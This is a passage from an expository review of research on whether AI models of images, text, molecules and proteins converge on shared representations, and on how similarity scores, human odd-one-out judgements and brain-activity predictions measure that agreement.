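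One of their criticisms is mainly about the score. If each picture has eleven captions, the captions nearest to any one caption may all describe the same picture, which lowers the ordinary neighbour score even if the models haven't changed. A real picture can fit many descriptions, and vice versa, so a low score on realistic data can overstate how much the models disagree.

### The dispute over what converges

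Gröger and colleagues compared a local test that ignores distances with global tests that use them. If the results disagree, the cause could be either the scale of the tests or their use of distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two explanations with a global test that ignores distances.

You et al. compared how pairs of models represent the 1,024 items. For each model, they used the distances between its representations to find the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every item. Each tree has 1,023 links, and the researchers counted how many appeared in both models' trees. All 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would predict, even after calibration, and more capable models generally shared more. The researchers concluded that models converge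 on a structure that spans the whole collection as well as on local neighbourhoods.

You et al. then gave each shared road less credit the more its length differed between the two models. When a 10 percent difference removed about 60 percent of a road's credit, the average score fell to 35 percent of its original value. When a 1 percent difference removed nearly as much, the score fell below 6 percent of its original value. Neighbour scores fell by almost the same amounts. Some fall was certain because the test was harder, but the advantage of larger models also faded, which is more telling. They think the important distinction, at both scales, is between which items are connected and how far apart they are.

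A month later, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the shortest network always includes the road from each town to its nearest neighbour. These roads made up about 88 percent of the shared roads across the models they studied, so most of the "global" score repeated the neighbour score, with one neighbour instead of ten. The remaining roads, which join clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly every pair of models, but there was no clear sign that they matched better in larger models.

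Shi and colleagues also questioned the calibration that had removed global convergence. The average CKA after shuffling is

√(D₁ × D₂) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of items and D₁ and D₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two representations use. With 1,024 items and 100 effective dimensions each, that is about 0.1. If the language model's representation uses 400, it is about 0.2. The correction is therefore larger for some layers than for others, and a search for the highest shuffled score tends to find the layers with the largest correction, which may not be where the models really agree. In one family of language models, LLaMA, calibration turned a rising trend with size (a correlation of 0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). In another, Pythia, it barely changed the trend. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated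 trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

Shi and colleagues found another weakness that affects everyone's results. Before comparing models, Huh and colleagues clip unusually large values in the representations. When Shi and colleagues did this at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, scores rose with model size, but without clipping they fell. This happened with nearest-neighbour scores as well as CKA. BLOOMZ is only one family with a handful of sizes, but a trend that depends on such a small choice is weak evidence for a claim about reality.

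By October 2026, the two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that image and language models agree on broad categories far more than chance would explain, and that they disagree about exact distances. Koepke and colleagues think that full convergence would require finer agreement, and that this is missing. Shi and colleagues reply that agreement collapses in larger collections at least partly because the test is harder there, since the ten nearest items are much closer together. But their own measurements also show a real difference between kinds of model. When they enlarged a collection 64-fold, the typical pair of one image model and one language model kept about 9 percent of its original overlap. At the typical rates of decline, two image models would keep about 40 percent, and two copies of one language model trained from different random starts would keep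 nearly all of it.

Shi and colleagues attribute much of the dispute to how strict the tests are. If two models agree on every distance, they must also agree on every neighbour, but the reverse doesn't hold, so a pair can pass a test of neighbours and fail a stricter test of distances. Image and language models also order distances differently. Shi and colleagues checked whether a language model's distances were an image model's distances stretched unevenly, with their order unchanged, and found that such stretching explained almost none of the mismatch left by a straight-line conversion.

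This level of agreement would be useful to the forester but limited. She and the model might both separate conifers from broadleaves but differ on which of two oaks is more like a third.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why an object might have the same neighbours in two models but at different distances. Each object has a few attributes from a long list. A lighthouse, for example, is tall, coastal and built by people. If two models register the same attributes but weight them differently, objects that share many attributes will be neighbours in both models, but the distances between them will differ. To test this, they used sparse autoencoders to break each model's representations into features, which often matched across models better than the original representations did. This account is encouraging for interpretability,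 because the shared part would be a list of attributes that a person could learn to read.

### Similar representations, different reasoning

Even close agreement between two models' representations may not show that the models use them in the same way. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was higher on problems that most of the models failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), and neighbour scores differed in the same direction, whereas models should be most alike on problems they get right if convergence reflects a better grasp of reality.

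Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, whereas science questions can be answered correctly in many ways. They offer this explanation after the fact, but it fits the argument that harder demands leave fewer workable representations.

Usama and Chang also split each model's layers at the first point where a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, so the models represented the problems similarly at first and diverged as they worked towards an answer. A probe trained to predict one model's success also predicted another's 66 percent of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 63 percent of the time. When they removed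 the information the probe relied on, between 1.5 and 5.5 percent of answers changed, so two models can evidently both contain a concept without either using it much.

Their baseline makes all the high CKA scores harder to interpret. Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, while trained networks scored 0.612. Much of the similarity between language models on this measure may therefore come from their shared design, as we would expect from the calibration work, and training can make models less alike. The difference between the scores on hard and easy problems is more informative than either score alone, because the same models produced both.

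### A shared world or shared photographers?

Even if image and language models do converge on broad categories, people supplied nearly everything that went into the comparison. Wikipedia's editors chose the pictures and wrote their captions. Three of the five groups of image models in the original cross-modal test had learned from human labels or captions, and the other two from photographs alone. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a further human influence, since researchers often set out to build systems that resemble people and may drop designs that don't.

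*An ontology of representations* argues that AI systems are converging on the world as human instruments and theories present it. On that view, a natural reading of these results is that the models agree because they have all learned from the same human selection. We would also expect such a selection to preserve broad categories, since an editor illustrating an article on lighthouses needs a picture of a lighthouse but doesn't care which way it faces. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and other text models agree more about common words than rare ones. They attribute this to the larger number of examples, which reduces noise, but it also means that agreement is highest where people have written most.

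Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add the philosophical objection that a similarity score can't show what a pattern inside a network represents. A pattern that responds to dogs may also respond to horses in bad light. Two networks could share that pattern and score well whether it represents only dogs or both dogs and badly lit horses. They argue that finding out which it represents requires looking at what the rest of the network does with the pattern. They think the evidence so far supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

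The best reply is that people choose what goes into the data but not how those things are related. A photographer decides to photograph a wolf, but doesn't decide that wolves look more like dogs than like buses. Huh and colleagues worked out which colours are similar from how often they occur near each other in photographs, and separately from language models trained only on text. Both results roughly matched how similar people perceive the colours to be. Nobody arranged the pixels in the photographs to match the sentences, so the agreement must come from something that both reflect.

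This reply answers the objection that people created the agreement, but it doesn't show that a learner with different data would draw the same distinctions. Cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes respond to roughly those bands of light, and a camera designed for bees' vision would record ultraviolet. If the shared structure comes from the world, it should also appear in models trained on data that people neither framed nor described. Models of atoms and molecules come closer to meeting that condition, but Shi and colleagues note that the first studies of them conflict.

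## Image models trained without labels: measuring how human their concepts are

Most of the models in the last section learned from labels or captions, and most of the tests compared one model with another. Some image models use neither labels nor captions, which brings them a step closer to training without human data, and researchers have compared several of them directly with people. These models use *self-supervised learning*, in which a model trains on raw data by predicting hidden parts of it or matching altered copies of it. The best known are Meta's DINO models.

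### What a DINO model still gets from people

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the third version learns. A program cuts ten pieces out of each photograph, two large and eight small. One network, the student, has to produce the same output for a small piece that a second network, the teacher, produces for a large one. The teacher is a running average of the student's past states, so it brings in no outside knowledge. If the small piece shows a dog's ear and the large one shows the whole dog on a beach, the student has to detect something the two have in common. Giving every photograph the same output would also work, so training penalizes outputs that bunch together. The program also hides patches of the picture, and the student has to predict the teacher's representation of them.

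People shape the training data, even though the network is never told what a picture shows. The team started with about 17 billion photographs from public Instagram posts that had passed the platform's content moderation. A program used the previous DINO model to group the photographs by similarity and drew evenly from the groups, which left 1.689 billion. The team then added pictures resembling those in certain research collections, along with some of the collections themselves. ImageNet, one of these collections, supplied 10 percent of the training batches. Its pictures illustrate 1,000 named categories, so they carry hints about the categories even without the names.

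In a shorter training run, this selection raised accuracy on a test of identifying plant and animal species from 70.1 percent with the raw pool of photographs to 87.0 percent with the selected mix. Even without labels, the training data reflected people's choices about what to photograph, post and keep.

### Choosing the odd one out

Psychologists can test a person's concepts without using names by showing three pictures and asking which is least like the other two. Researchers can give a model the same test, and guessing gets a third of the answers right.

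To get a model's choice, a computer scores how similar each pair of pictures is by multiplying the matching numbers in their representations and adding up the results. The picture left out of the most similar pair is the odd one out. For example, suppose a representation has only two numbers. The first is large for green, leafy pictures and the second is large for animals. A lizard on a leaf is (3, 1), a fern is (3, 0) and a goldfish is (0, 2).

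- Lizard and fern: 3 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 9
- Lizard and goldfish: 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2
- Fern and goldfish: 3 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0

The model pairs the lizard with the fern and rejects the goldfish, whereas most people would reject the fern. Real models make similar mistakes. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) found that one label-trained network represented lizards close to some plants and fruits because the images had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

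A model can choose wrongly even when it has the concept. The model in the example encodes which pictures show animals but gives this little weight. If we divide the first number by three and triple the second, the lizard becomes (1, 3), the fern (1, 0) and the goldfish (0, 6). The lizard and goldfish now score 18 and the lizard and fern score 1, so the fern becomes the odd one out. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear map, a more elaborate version of this adjustment, to a large set of human choices.

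People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can do. In THINGS, a standard collection of pictures of 1,854 objects, the limit is about 66.7 percent. Muttenthaler and colleagues collected further choices from 473 people, using triplets with pictures from three quite different categories, triplets from a single category, and triplets with two pictures from one category and one from another. For all three kinds, the human benchmark is how often one person agrees with the majority of the others. A model can beat this benchmark because the majority's choice is more consistent than any individual's.

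An earlier version of the same paper (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) gives the percentages for each model. The five networks below have the same basic design and size.

| Network | What it learned from | THINGS | THINGS, after the linear map | Different categories | Same category | Two and one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet pictures with labels | 34.9 | 45.5 | 36.1 | 46.0 | 88.7 |
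| DINOv1 | ImageNet pictures alone | 46.8 | 56.8 | 52.4 | 62.9 | 90.1 |
| DINOv2 | A larger set of pictures alone | 51.2 | 60.5 | 57.4 | 57.7 | 89.7 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with captions | 43.2 | 61.5 | 46.9 | 53.4 | 82.0 |
| CapPa | Pictures with captions | 40.6 | 61.0 | 43.0 | 49.4 | 70.4 |
| Human benchmark | | 66.7 | 66.7 | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because both networks learned from ImageNet, but only one was trained with the labels. The network trained without labels matched human choices more often on every test. On THINGS, the network trained with labels did barely better than guessing.

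Although the labels came from people, training on them rewards a network for telling 1,000 categories apart, which it can do perfectly while placing lizards closer to ferns than to goldfish. Using a larger network didn't help either. The smallest label-trained network scored 39.3 percent on THINGS and the largest scored 34.8 percent, which fits poorly with the idea that larger networks converge on one representation that people share.

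The effect of captions is harder to judge. The caption-trained networks' choices were less human than DINOv2's at first, but about a point more human after the linear map had adjusted all the networks. They also learned from different pictures, so captions may not have caused either difference. An earlier study, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), found that training data and objective mattered far more than a network's size or design. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that models trained on images and text also ranked above self-supervised ones in that study, so the order seems to depend on which models one compares.

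The same team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model trained on text as well as pictures, by asking it in words which picture was least like the others. It scored 61.3, 61.3 and 89.9 percent on the three kinds of triplet. DINOv2, which was trained without text, scored less than 4 points lower on each.

### How much the scores are worth

For these networks, the linear map has 768 by 768 weights, about 590,000 in total, all fitted to people's choices. A high score after this mapping therefore shows that the representation contains the information needed to predict human choices, but not that the model itself groups things as people do.

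The unadjusted scores show that networks trained without labels are weak on broad categories. DINOv2 scored 57.4 percent, and although the human benchmark is 61.9, a network can score higher than that. Muttenthaler and colleagues used an adjusted caption-trained model to label ten million triplets with roughly human choices, then trained the other networks further on them. DINOv2 rose to 68.6 percent on triplets from different categories. On triplets from a single category, DINOv1 didn't improve, because its original 62.9 percent was already the best score of any network. A network can therefore learn without labels which of two dogs a third dog resembles about as well as any model tested, but it is worse at grouping a dog with a fish rather than with something that only looks like a dog.

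The further training also helped the networks learn new categories from a single example of each. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases, and DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. But most of the tests asked the networks to sort pictures into categories that people had named, which gave a more human arrangement an advantage. The gains therefore may not support the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that human categories are good summaries of the world.

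### The same answer for different reasons

Another measure is whether a model and a person make the same mistakes. Suppose each identifies 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on about 64 pictures and both wrong on about 4, for a total of 68. If the actual total is 84, which is halfway from 68 to 100, their *error consistency* is 0.5. This is more informative than accuracy, because two equally accurate systems can fail on completely different pictures. But a high score might only mean that some of the pictures were blurred, and so hard for both. A DINO model also doesn't name what is in a picture, so someone first has to train a classifier on top of it with human labels, and the mistakes may partly reflect those labels.

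Response times allow a related comparison that needs no labels. If a model organised things as people do, its similarity scores within a triplet should be most even for the triplets people take longest over. For triplets from different categories, Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no relationship between evenness and response time in the original networks, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.18. The correlations were 0.21 to 0.43 for triplets with two pictures from one category, where the right answer is usually obvious.

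Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the reasons behind the choices. They took 4.7 million human choices on THINGS and generated 20 million from VGG-16, an older network trained on ImageNet labels. For each set, they used a program to find a short list of properties, and each object's score on them, that predicted the choices. It found 68 properties for people and 70 for the network. Raters who didn't know which list a property came from then judged whether it concerned how things look, what they are, or both. People's properties were mostly about what things are, such as being food, while the network relied much more on looks, such as being round or green, or on both.

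The properties overlapped, and the best-matched pair had a correlation of 0.80. But even good matches could be misleading. The network had a property that seemed to mean "animal", but it was very low for some pictures of animals and high for some pictures of cages and wire mesh, possibly because animals in photographs are often behind bars. In many triplets, people and the network also rejected the same picture because of different properties. A score based only on choices would have counted these agreements as evidence of shared concepts.

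Mahner and colleagues had checked the network's properties with three common interpretability methods. They made heat maps of the parts of a picture that mattered, generated new pictures that scored as high as possible, and edited the colour, shape and background of existing pictures. The results of all three largely supported the names people had given the properties. Only a direct, picture-by-picture comparison with human scores revealed the cages. An ecologist who finds a "healthy tree" feature in a forest model and confirms it with the same three methods could make the same mistake.

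VGG-16 was trained with labels, so these results don't necessarily apply to DINO. Mahner and colleagues found the same bias towards visual appearance in four other networks, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from captions. On the odd-one-out task, DINO models handled broad categories better than the label-trained network did, which gives some reason to doubt that a network trained without any words would rely on appearance even more.

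### When someone searches for disagreement

All of these tests use ordinary photographs. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) point out in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that people have to search actively to find disagreements like the earlier one, where faint noise made a classifier label an apple as a toaster.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan built the multi-resolution classifier from the earlier example of the cloud and the mountain. It receives four copies of each picture, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with small random shifts and added noise. This design is inspired by the human eye, which is always moving and has sharp vision only at the centre. The classifier also combines predictions from several layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the middle layers still represent the picture as a dog, and only the last few layers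 change.

When attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, or about 3 percent, the classifier still labelled about 72 percent of pictures correctly with 10 categories and 48 percent with 100. An attacker also had to make meaningful changes to a picture to fool it. These results suggested that a fairly simple design change had given the network much more human concepts.

The classifier's robustness didn't hold up against stronger attacks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained it from its published code and tested it in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Accuracy under attack fell from 62 to 11 percent with 10 categories, and from 48 to 14 percent with 100. Some of the successful changes to the images made sense to a person, such as those that turned a cat into a dog, but others didn't. Zhang and colleagues conclude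 that a network whose changes people can interpret may still be easy to fool.

The cloud and mountain example therefore supports a weaker conclusion than it first seemed to. The network's architecture did affect what large changes to a picture look like, which is evidence that human-likeness depends partly on architecture. But the network's boundary between "cloud" and "mountain" still differs from ours, and a change of 3 percent is often enough to cross it. These results needn't contradict the 2022 finding that architecture hardly affects odd-one-out choices, because those choices involve only ordinary photographs, where such differences rarely show up.

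These experiments used classifiers trained on labels. Fort and Lakshminarayanan note that caption-trained models such as CLIP have the same weakness. A DINO model doesn't output labels, but someone could still search for a faint change to a picture of a lizard that would make the model represent it as similar to pictures of ferns.

### Predicting brain activity

A third measure uses brain activity instead of behaviour. A scanner records activity in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called *voxels*, while people look at photographs. Researchers give a model the same photographs and, for each voxel, fit a formula like a linear probe's that predicts the activity from the model's representation. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity on new photographs.

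Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, did this with DINOv3 and recordings from eight people. The best voxel scored 0.45, so the model accounted for about 20 percent of the variation there. The average was 0.09, up from 0.03 before training. Brain recordings are too noisy for any model to get close to 1, but most of the activity in most voxels remains unexplained.

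DINOv3 matched the brain better in the order of events than in the amounts. In separate recordings of the brain's magnetic field, DINOv3's early layers best predicted the first responses to a picture and its later layers best predicted later responses, with a correlation of 0.96. During training, the network came to resemble first the visual areas at the back of the brain and last the prefrontal areas, which mature late in children. Raugel and colleagues caution that DINOv3 processes pictures in stages by design, so other kinds of network might not show this order.

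A deeper problem with brain scores is that very different networks get similar ones. Raugel and colleagues note that earlier studies found resemblances to the brain across a wide range of designs and training methods. In their own experiment, the smallest DINOv3 model, with 21 million adjustable numbers, scored 0.096, and one with 1.1 billion scored 0.107. If nearly all competent networks predict brain activity about equally well, a good score doesn't show which of them has our concepts.

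The fitting step is partly responsible. The largest DINOv3 model represents a picture with 4,096 numbers, and each voxel gets its own set of weights. Suppose a voxel responds to faces and the model has no concept of a face, only numbers for roundness and skin tones. A weighted sum of those numbers would predict the voxel quite well on ordinary photographs, but would wrongly predict a response to a peach. Longer representations give the fit more numbers to combine. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies of language models and the brain. One of those studies compared trained models with untrained ones whose representations were equally long, and the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Larger DINOv3 models also have longer representations, so the same effect could account for some of their small lead.

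A more hopeful explanation is that different networks score alike because they share some of the same representations. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions in networks with varied designs and objectives, and found that some recur across networks, including high-level properties as well as simple image features. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* cites evidence that the features networks share match the human visual cortex better than those specific to one network. But it describes it as unclear whether the shared features are object categories or things like edges and colours. Edges would be a much less interesting finding, since any system that processes photographs needs to detect them.

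### Satellites and microscopes

Raugel and colleagues also ran the experiment that bears most directly on the role of human data. They trained three copies of one DINOv3 design on 10 million images each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images, and one on microscope images of cells. The satellite images were a random sample, so no photographer had centered anything interesting in the frame.

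Training improved the brain scores of all three models, and even pictures of cells helped a model predict how a human brain responds to everyday scenes. The satellite and cell models partly matched the brain, in the early visual areas. Raugel and colleagues attribute this match to simple statistics that all these kinds of image share. The model trained on ordinary photographs did better in most regions, from the first visual area to the prefrontal cortex.

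The satellite and cell models may have scored lower because the people in the scanner were looking at ordinary scenes, which those models had never encountered. A person who had only ever looked down a microscope might also struggle with a street. Raugel and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity matters for human brains too, since they have had no practice with satellite images or cells. This makes it harder to conclude from the scores that simple visual features are natural abstractions while higher concepts depend on human data.

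A satellite model's concepts can look more human when it is given the kind of image it was trained on. Siméoni and colleagues trained a DINOv3 model on aerial images without labels, then coloured one such image according to the three main ways the model's representation varied across it. Roads, houses and greenery were clearly separated. They also differ in colour and texture, so the model might be separating them by appearance alone. A good test would be whether it groups a green roof with houses or with greenery.

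## Models of molecules, materials and proteins: convergence on data people did not write

A satellite image has no photographer, but much of what it shows is roads, roofs and fields that people made. Models of atoms and proteins learn from data further removed from people. Nobody has ever seen the forces inside a crystal or chosen the order of the amino acids in haemoglobin. If two such models agree, it can't be because the same editors picked their pictures.

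### What people still put in

An *interatomic potential* is a model that predicts the total energy of a molecule or crystal, and the force on each atom, from the elements and positions of its atoms. It learns from simulations based on quantum mechanics. A *protein language model* learns from proteins, which are chains of amino acids that biologists write as strings of letters, one for each amino acid. During training, a program hides about 15 percent of the letters and the model predicts them from the rest. Evolution produced these sequences, and they contain no human language.

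People still decide what goes into the data. Chemists chose the molecules in QM9, a standard collection of about 134,000 small organic molecules, and the method used to simulate them. Exact quantum calculations are infeasible for nearly all of these structures, so the simulations use one of several approximations, which can give different energies for the same crystal.

File formats also encode human concepts. Some chemistry models read molecules as text in a notation called SMILES, where ethanol is CCO. SMILES specifies how the atoms connect, so the chemist's concept of a bond is already in the input. An interatomic potential receives the atoms' positions without bonds, but its input still labels each atom's element.

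Finally, some networks have physics built into their design. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. *Equivariant* networks always obey this rule because their designers, who already knew it, built it in. Other networks have to learn it from examples.

### Fifty-nine models compared

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models on five datasets of molecules, materials and proteins. The models are less varied than 59 separate designs would be, because about ten are versions of a single design, nine come from three general-purpose language models given different prompts or inputs, and one is a random baseline.

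The comparison used four measures. The main one is a local version of CKA, which counts a pair of structures only if they are near neighbours in both models' representations. *Distance correlation* uses the distances between all the structures. *Intrinsic dimension* estimates the smallest number of variables needed to describe a representation, and *information imbalance* measures how well neighbours in one model's representation predict neighbours in another's.

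Models that receive molecules as text represented them similarly to models that receive three-dimensional positions. The similarity scores were well below those between models with the same kind of input, but above the highest that Huh and colleagues had found between image and language models. Edamadaka and colleagues attribute this similarity to the molecules in QM9 being close to their lowest-energy shapes. A list of bonds therefore almost determines the shape, so both kinds of model receive nearly the same information. Scores between models of protein sequences and models of protein structures were nearly twice as high as the best score between text and three-dimensional models of molecules.

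The general-purpose language models' representations also matched those of the chemistry models when the language models received molecules as SMILES strings. When one language model received the same kind of molecule as a table of coordinates, its representations were close to noise. At least for these models, the agreement depended on a notation that chemists invented.

Models with very different designs had representations of similar intrinsic dimension, about 5 for QM9 and about 10 for OMat24, a collection of inorganic materials. That fits the claim that the world can be summarized in few dimensions. But two representations can have the same number of dimensions even if those dimensions capture different properties.

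The paper takes its title from the finding that materials models that predicted energies more accurately were more similar to the most accurate one, Meta's UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues tested each model's predictions of the energies of 1,000 OMat24 structures. Because the models had learned from different approximations, the researchers first subtracted the part of each energy that a simple formula could predict from the number of atoms of each element, then compared the models' errors on the remainder.

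Shared training data probably explains some of this. UMA Medium and many of the other models tested were trained on OMat24, and Edamadaka and colleagues found that on familiar materials, two models trained on the same data match each other better than two with the same design. But the trend also appears within single families as models with the same design and data get larger, which shared data can't explain.

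On the small molecules in QM9, most models became more similar to the best one, this time a version of Orb, as their errors fell. MACE-OFF was an exception, with a low error but a representation unlike the others. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that it found a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, since Orb does much better than MACE-OFF does on a more varied test. Even so, a model can predict accurately in a narrow domain without the common representation.

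### When the models agree and are wrong

The same study then tested the models on molecules from OMol25, which includes large biological molecules and compounds of transition metals. These molecules were unlike those most of the materials models had been trained on. Nearly all the models predicted badly, and by some measures they agreed with one another more than before.

Information imbalance shows this most clearly. For each structure, a computer finds its nearest neighbour in model A, then finds where that neighbour ranks among all the neighbours in model B. With N structures,

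Δ(A → B) = (2 / N) × average rank

If the nearest neighbours in A's representation have an average rank of 500 in B's, among 50,000 structures, the imbalance is 0.02, and A's representation contains most of the information in B's. If the ranks are random, the imbalance is about 1. On familiar materials, pairs of weak models had high imbalances in both directions because their representations were flawed in different ways. On the unfamiliar molecules, most pairs had low imbalances in both directions.

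Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that nearly all the models had collapsed onto a low-information representation that lacks what they would need to make predictions about these molecules. If two models represented little about a large molecule except its size and elements, they would sort a thousand molecules in nearly the same order, but both would leave out the shapes that determine the energies.

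Agreement between models is good evidence of truth when there are many ways to be wrong and the models are unlikely to make the same error. These models, however, shared a source of error. On unfamiliar molecules, models with the same architecture resembled one another most, whatever their training data, so the similarity came largely from their designers' choices. A chemist who trusted a prediction about an unfamiliar molecule because several models represented it alike could be most confident where the models had learned least. The local neighbour score was lower on these molecules, so it would have given some warning.

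This result is consistent with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which concerns learners that predict well. But it means a high similarity score is weak evidence until someone has checked how well the models predict.

### Chance, relatives and conflicting scores

The correction for chance that changed the results for image and language models could also matter here. It adjusts for the number of dimensions and for searching through layers to find the best match. The second adjustment isn't needed here, because Edamadaka and colleagues compared only the last layer of each model. As for dimensions, by the earlier formula for the average CKA of shuffled pairs, two representations with 100 effective dimensions each would score about 0.002 by chance on 50,000 structures. The measures used here aren't ordinary CKA, but chance is unlikely to account for much of the alignment in samples that large.

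The rise in scores with accuracy is less certain because it was measured on samples of only 1,000 structures. Chance scores are about fifty times higher at that sample size, and they would rise with accuracy if the better models use more dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that Edamadaka and colleagues never compared their scores with those of shuffled pairs, so a correction could reverse the trend, as it did for the LLaMA language models. The random baseline doesn't measure how well two trained models would match by chance.

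Shi and colleagues raise a different problem for proteins. The 25 nearest neighbours among 50,000 proteins are the closest 0.05 percent, and many may be evolutionary relatives with similar sequences and shapes. A sequence model and a structure model could then agree just because both detect that the proteins are related. Shi and colleagues propose checking how much of the agreement goes beyond what a simple count of matching amino acids would produce.

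Findings differ on how much interatomic potentials have in common. Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, compared seven of them by describing each atom by its similarity to 100 reference atoms, which put all the models in the same coordinates. The models arranged atoms in broadly similar ways, especially three versions of one design, MACE. But neighbour overlap was below 0.38 for every pair, and near zero between the two Orb models and the equivariant ones. Edamadaka and colleagues, however, had found a strong match between one type of Orb model and MACE.

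Shi and colleagues list several possible causes of the conflict. Edamadaka and colleagues averaged over all the atoms in a structure, while Li and Walsh compared single atoms. The two teams also used different materials and scores. The reference atoms may also have contributed, since Li and Walsh report that neighbour overlap was higher before the conversion.

One of their smaller experiments suggests that the models really do differ on details. Titanium dioxide can form crystals with different arrangements of the same atoms. Each model represented two of these crystals almost identically, with a similarity of at least 0.95. Li and Walsh then isolated the small difference between the two crystals in each model. The largest MACE model's representation of that difference had a similarity of less than 0.5 with those of the other models. Image and language models also differed mainly on fine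 distinctions.

Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, went beyond checking for similar neighbours and tried to reconstruct each of four models' representations from another's with a linear map. The average error was 0.66, where 0 is perfect, which leaves about 44 percent of the variation unexplained. Fitting a separate map to each small neighbourhood cut the average error to 0.37, which leaves about 14 percent unexplained.

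Chorna and colleagues didn't find this surprising. A model could in principle store the energy in the first number of its internal representation and use the others for something unrelated, because training on energies only weakly constrains them. When someone tries to interpret such a model, a translation that works for the energy may therefore miss much of what else the model contains.

### Agreement with models, with science and with everyday life

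The scores so far measure only whether models converge with one another. A model can also converge with human science or with everyday human concepts, and one kind of convergence doesn't guarantee the others. For example, two protein models agree with each other if both represent haemoglobin as similar to myoglobin, a related protein in muscle. If each also has a feature for the pocket that holds the iron-containing haem group, they agree with biochemistry too, but they could do all this without anything like the everyday concept of blood.

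In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues make a related proposal for astronomy. Astrophysicists already have a compact description of galaxies that works, so researchers can compare a model with the physical quantities in that description as well as with other models.

Li and Walsh averaged each model's representations of all the atoms of an element and found that elements from the same group of the periodic table clustered together. Fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine formed a smooth sequence. The models receive each atom's element as input but learn only from energies and forces, so the grouping has to come from how the elements behave in the simulations. A version of MACE with random weights showed no such structure. Chemists worked out the periodic table in the nineteenth century from how substances react, without any knowledge of quantum mechanics. The models arrived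 at the same groups by a very different route, which is about the best evidence in this field for a natural abstraction.

### Naming the features of a protein model

Proteins allow a broader test, because biologists have spent decades labelling them. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest version of ESM-2, a widely used protein language model. This version represents each amino acid with 320 numbers at each of six layers. The autoencoders split each layer into 10,240 features, which Simon and Zou compared with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of expert-reviewed proteins. The concepts included binding sites, where a protein attaches to another molecule, and recurring structural patterns.

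In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, while at most 46 of the model's neurons did in any layer. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and repeated the procedure, hundreds of features matched single types of amino acid but none matched a biological concept, so the biological concepts came from training.

Simon and Zou use a generous definition of a match, which keeps features from scoring low just because they mark only a small part of a region. One feature is active on just two positions in a type of protein region that is hundreds of amino acids long, and never elsewhere. Because it covers only 1.1 percent of the region, it would score about 0.02 out of 1 on F1, a standard measure that combines how accurately a feature picks out a region with how much of the region it covers. Simon and Zou instead count a region as found if the feature is active anywhere inside it,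 which raises the score to 1. This is a little like crediting a feature for front doors with the concept "house". The feature reliably finds the region that biologists named, but it may not group the whole region together.

Simon and Zou also tested whether the model uses some of its features. In collagen, the protein that gives skin and tendons their strength, every third amino acid is glycine. They found three features that are active on such repeats and increased their activation at one glycine. The model then gave a higher probability to glycine three positions further along. Increasing the activation of features for glycine in general changed only the prediction at the same position. So the model uses the repeat pattern, but this is a much simpler concept than a binding site.

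### The features without names

Swiss-Prot concepts account for fewer than 20 percent of the features across the layers of ESM-2. A longer list of labels doesn't seem to change this much. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a test with 9,276 concepts on ESM-C, a newer protein language model, in which 21.3 percent of features received a label, compared with 1.1 percent in an untrained set of features. Most of the labelled features in ESM-C detect protein families. Agreement on families is probably the easiest kind to get, since biologists also assign them largely by comparing sequences.

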